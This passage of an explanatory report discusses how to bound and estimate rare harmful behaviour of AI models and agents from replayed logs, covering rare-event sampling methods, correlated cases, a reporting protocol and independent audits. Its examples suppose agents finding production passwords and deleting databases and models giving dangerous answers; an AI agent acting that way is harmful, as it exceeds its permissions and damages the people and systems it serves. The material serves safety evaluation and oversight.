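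Looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed takes more data. Williams and colleagues assumed that they would notice a new behaviour in their audit once it had appeared ten times, and allowed for up to ten new behaviours. To keep the total chance of missing any of them to 5%, they allowed each at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. That requires about 20 expected appearances in n conversations, so the upper limit on each behaviour's rate is about 20/n. With roughly 700,000 conversations, they could rule out new behaviours only above a rate of about 1 in 35,000, whereas the rule of three would give a limit of about 1 in 233,000.

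Related cases also weaken the evidence. If a session contains $m$ turns and $\rho$ is the correlation between failures within it, the number of independent cases is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With 10 turns per session and a correlation of 0.3 between turns in the same session, 100,000 turns provide about as much evidence as 27,000 independent ones. A replay with no detected failures then supports an upper limit on the failure rate of 1 in 9,000 instead of 1 in 33,000, or about 1 in 7,200 if the grader catches only 80% of failures. The correlation can't be estimated from a replay with no detected failures, so the developer has to estimate it from earlier failures or cautiously count each session as a single case.

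Running the same cases again doesn't solve this. If a company replays 500 tasks 200 times each, it has 100,000 runs but only 500 situations. Xu and colleagues make the same point about trading agents, noting that reruns do not create new market histories.

### What more data cannot fix

These corrections all assume that live cases resemble the recorded ones. Suppose a share $\phi$ of live tasks is of a kind that the log doesn't contain, and the agent fails in a share $p_{\text{new}}$ of them. After a clean replay of $n$ old tasks, the limit on the live failure rate is

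$$(1-\phi)\frac{3}{n} + \phi\,p_{\text{new}}$$

Replaying more old tasks shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged. If 1% of live tasks use a new payment service and the agent fails on one in 1,000 of those, the overall failure rate is at least 1 in 100,000, even after a billion clean replays. The company can't estimate $p_{\text{new}}$ from the log, so it has to test the new service separately or exclude it from the claim.

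### Estimating harms too rare to observe

A developer can often estimate the rate of a rare harm with fewer replays by oversampling risky cases and then weighting the results by how common those cases are. Suppose the software company's agent has access to the production database in 1% of its tasks. The company replays 100,000 of these tasks and finds nine harmful deletions. Multiplying that rate by 1% gives an estimate of nine deletions per 10 million tasks overall. A random sample of all tasks would need to include about 10 million to find as many.

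The remaining 99% of tasks still need a limit on their failure rate. If the company replays 100,000 of them without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 100,000, which is about 33 times the estimate for the risky tasks. The method therefore measures a known danger efficiently, but the limit on total harm depends mostly on the tasks the company thought were safe. Proof that the agent can't reach the database in those tasks would help more than further replays.

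*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) automates the search for risky cases. It uses a small number of runs to find which inputs tend to cause errors, then samples those inputs more often and reweights the results. It measured error rates between 0.1% and 0.01% with a standard error of about 1% of the rate. At an error rate of 0.01%, plain sampling would need about 100 million cases to be that precise. The method depends on errors being concentrated in inputs it can identify.

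Sometimes a harmful answer is rare because of the model's random choices rather than an unusual input. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five small models 313 harmful questions 10,000 times each. Llama-3.1-8B answered 74% of the questions harmfully at least once, but only 1.6% when it gave its single most likely answer. Sampling one random answer per question gives a fair estimate of the average rate of harmful answers across many questions, but it shows little about whether any particular question is safe.

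To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues made a less safe version of the model by altering its internal activations. They sampled answers from that version and corrected for the difference with the importance weighting described earlier. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000, which is 10 to 20 times fewer than plain sampling requires.

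The estimates were very sensitive to wording. For one question, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 8 million, but it rose to 28% under the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings. The lower figure is hard to verify because the check used only 10,000 plain samples per question.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested a similar method on events whose probabilities they could establish independently, down to one in a billion. They trained a copy of the model to produce the event more often, then reweighted its outputs. In the setting that was easiest to verify, this was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events rarer than one in ten million. With 128 samples per estimate, the error at the 95th percentile was still about a factor of 16. The tests used fixed prompts and models with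 at most 2.6 billion parameters.

Overlap is a problem here too. If an altered coding agent often deletes a database with a direct command but never by running a faulty migration script, the estimate will probably leave out deletions caused by scripts, even if those are more common with the original agent.

An estimate of zero may also mean that the search failed. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that some estimators return zero for the rarest events because they never find an input that triggers them. Others overestimate. In tests on very small models, the best choice depended on whether underestimates or overestimates were worse. For a severe harm, a developer should usually prefer an estimator that tends to overestimate.

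Another approach breaks a rare event into more common steps. If an agent finds a production password in one run in 1,000, and then deletes the database in one in 1,000 of those runs, both happen in one run in a million. The developer can save the runs that reach the password, continue each one many times, and multiply the two rates. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method, which shifts sampling towards unfinished outputs that seem more likely to end in the rare event. The method needs no second model, and it improved on plain sampling in safety-related tasks.

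*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to models whose weights the researchers couldn't see, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They estimated the probability of extremely long answers with as few as 200 evaluations. But their prompts came from an artificial distribution, and the probabilities varied substantially with the choice of distribution. The paper therefore presents the probabilities as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, not as estimates of how often such long answers occur in real use.

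The last approach is to extrapolate from the most extreme cases observed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability $p$ that each test query produces the harmful behaviour and convert it to a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$. If $Q(n)$ is the score that only one query in $n$ exceeds, then for large $n$ they assume a straight line:

$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\,Q(n) + b$$

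The method fits $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest test scores and extends the line to the number of queries expected in live use. In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions, it used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been off by a factor of thousands.

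Ten extreme queries are few to base a forecast on, and one unusual query can change the slope of the fitted line. Jones and colleagues also assume that live queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, but attackers have a strong incentive to send different ones. If the forecast is that a dangerous query will probably appear soon after release, the developer has a good reason to wait, but a forecast that none will appear soon is much weaker evidence that release is safe.

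None of these experiments estimated the rate of damage from long agent runs with real tools. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend their method to several turns with a simulated user, but leave the extension for later work. It would multiply the weights together at every step, as off-policy evaluation does.

### Which claim each replay supports

The kind of replay limits the claim as much as the number of cases does:

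| Kind of replay | Claim it supports | Claim it doesn't support | What to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling replies from random traffic | Harmful replies are rarer than a stated rate on similar traffic | Safety over whole runs or under attack | Adversarial tests, and monitoring after release |
| Recorded tool outputs | The agent behaves safely up to its first request that isn't in the log | Safety after that request | A rebuilt environment |
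| Imitated tools | One agent attempts a harmful action less often than another | A rate of actual damage | Checks against real tools, and a live trial with limited access |
| Rebuilt environment | Damage inside the container is rarer than a stated rate | Safety around people and services outside it | A live trial with limited access, and monitoring of outside actions |
| Past incidents | A fix reduces a known failure in similar situations | An overall failure rate, or the absence of new failures | A random sample of ordinary tasks, and adversarial variants |

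Adversarial tests can find weaknesses that ordinary traffic rarely exposes, but they can't measure the failure rate in live use because the tester chooses the attacks. A live trial includes real colleagues and services. As with a replay, 3,000 tasks without a failure support an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate, but restricting the agent's permissions reduces the harm from any failure.

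A developer can support a larger claim by combining a replay with a separate safeguard. Suppose 30,000 clean replays show that the agent attempts a harmful deletion in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. If a confirmation step stops all 300 test attempts, it probably misses fewer than 1 in 100. Multiplying the two limits gives less than one harmful deletion in a million tasks. Each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined claim holds with at least 90% confidence. Supporting a limit of one in a million with replays alone would take 3 million clean replays.

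This works only if live attempts are no harder to stop than the 300 in the test. If the safeguard is an engineer who approves commands, the engineer may check them less carefully as they come to trust the agent. A backup that the agent has no permission to change is a more reliable second safeguard.

### A protocol for reporting

Agent developers have no agreed standard for when they have tested enough. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) write that practitioners rely on project-specific judgments, such as an acceptable failure threshold. They cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7% to 8% of tests covered matters such as security, privacy and performance.

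Finance has written protocols for backtesting, but researchers often ignore the problems these protocols address. In *A Backtesting Protocol in the Era of Machine Learning* (2019), Arnott, Harvey and Markowitz ask researchers to record everything they try, to define the test sample in advance, and to admit that data they already know is not truly out-of-sample. They also ask firms to reward good research instead of good backtests. Xu and colleagues found no correction for multiple trials in any of the trading studies they reviewed. In *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026), Kong, Lee and colleagues checked 164 papers on language models in finance and found that 26.8% acknowledged look-ahead bias and 1.2% acknowledged survivorship bias.

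For an AI agent, a replay report should contain eight things:

1. A count of all trials, so that a lucky winner doesn't pass for a safe agent. The count depends on how the developer chose. In an example from Xu and colleagues, four prompts and three memory settings make 12 configurations, and five runs of each make 60 results. Choosing the best average means choosing among 12, while choosing the best single run means choosing among 60.
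2. A result on sealed data, which prevents engineers from tuning the agent to the test. Someone outside the team should hold these logs and record each time anyone uses them.
3. A dated information boundary, which helps prevent leaks from the future. It should give the model's training cutoff and the date of every document, tool and code version that the agent could reach.
4. A control arm, which prevents the developer from mistaking noise for improvement.
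5. A measure of environment fidelity, which exposes a replay that hides failures. It should include the share of runs that the developer had to drop and compare the old agent's replayed failure rate with its live one.
6. A simple baseline, such as the previous model's failure rate, so that a complicated forecast doesn't get credit for predicting that little will change.
7. A forecast with a range, registered before release and scored afterwards with the original graders, which stops the developer from redefining success.
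8. The conditions that void the claim, such as a new model version, wider permissions or much longer runs. These prevent people from citing an old result for a different system.

Kong and colleagues want core requirements to be pass or fail. This makes sense for the information boundary, because a larger sample can't fix a test in which the agent could look up the answer. But fidelity is a matter of degree, so the developer should report it as a number and make a weaker safety claim when it is lower.

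American law already regulates how investment advisers advertise backtests. The rule in *Investment Adviser Marketing* (2021), from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), covers "hypothetical performance", which includes backtests, according to Troutman's *The SEC’s New Marketing Rule* (2022). An adviser needs policies to ensure that such figures are relevant to the intended audience's finances and goals. *§ 5.07 Marketing and Advertising* adds that the adviser must explain the criteria and assumptions behind the figures and provide information about their risks, though for investors in private funds it is enough to offer the risk information.

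The latest SEC staff guidance, *Marketing Compliance* (January 2026), has no legal force. Its two new answers concern fees and paid endorsements, so the conditions for backtests have not changed, according to Mayer Brown's *SEC Staff Publishes New Marketing Rule FAQs* (2026). Private Equity Law Report's *Navigating Persistent Challenges and Ambiguities of the Marketing Rule* notes that most enforcement actions under the SEC's marketing rule have involved hypothetical performance. Brokers face tighter limits on discussing future performance, but their regulator, FINRA, has proposed loosening them, according to *FINRA Meets the Marketing Rule—Mostly* (Bartmann, Grossetti and colleagues, 2026).

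The SEC's rule doesn't prescribe a method of calculation, and its conditions for backtests don't require advisers to disclose how many they ran. An adviser could explain every assumption behind the best of 1,000 backtests without mentioning the other 999, although the general ban on misleading advertisements might still apply. AI developers could usefully copy the duty to explain assumptions, but they would have to add a requirement to report the number of trials.

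### Cost and private logs

Most of the protocol is cheap, since counting trials, dating the information, choosing a baseline, registering a forecast and listing the voiding conditions mainly require record-keeping. The control arm and the rebuilt environment cost more. If an agent run costs a dollar, 30,000 runs cost $30,000, and a control arm of the same size doubles that. Thirty million runs would cost $30 million without a control arm. A small company that can't afford a large replay can still report a small one honestly and give the agent fewer permissions.

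A harder objection is that outsiders can't see the logs. Williams and colleagues tried public conversations as a substitute, but these gave weaker forecasts, and they did not test a public substitute for agent work. They encourage other developers to measure how well public data predicts their own models' behaviour. Outside testers would then at least know how large an error to expect.

If the developer published the number of cases, the number of failures, the grader's measured sensitivity and the number of sessions, anyone could recalculate the limit, but they couldn't tell whether the developer had left out the worst logs. To check that, an independent auditor would have to draw the random sample inside the company and check the dropped runs. The auditor could then publish the totals without releasing any conversations. The auditor should also be able to inspect live incidents after release,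 because a developer that controls both the forecast and the count of failures could make the two agree.
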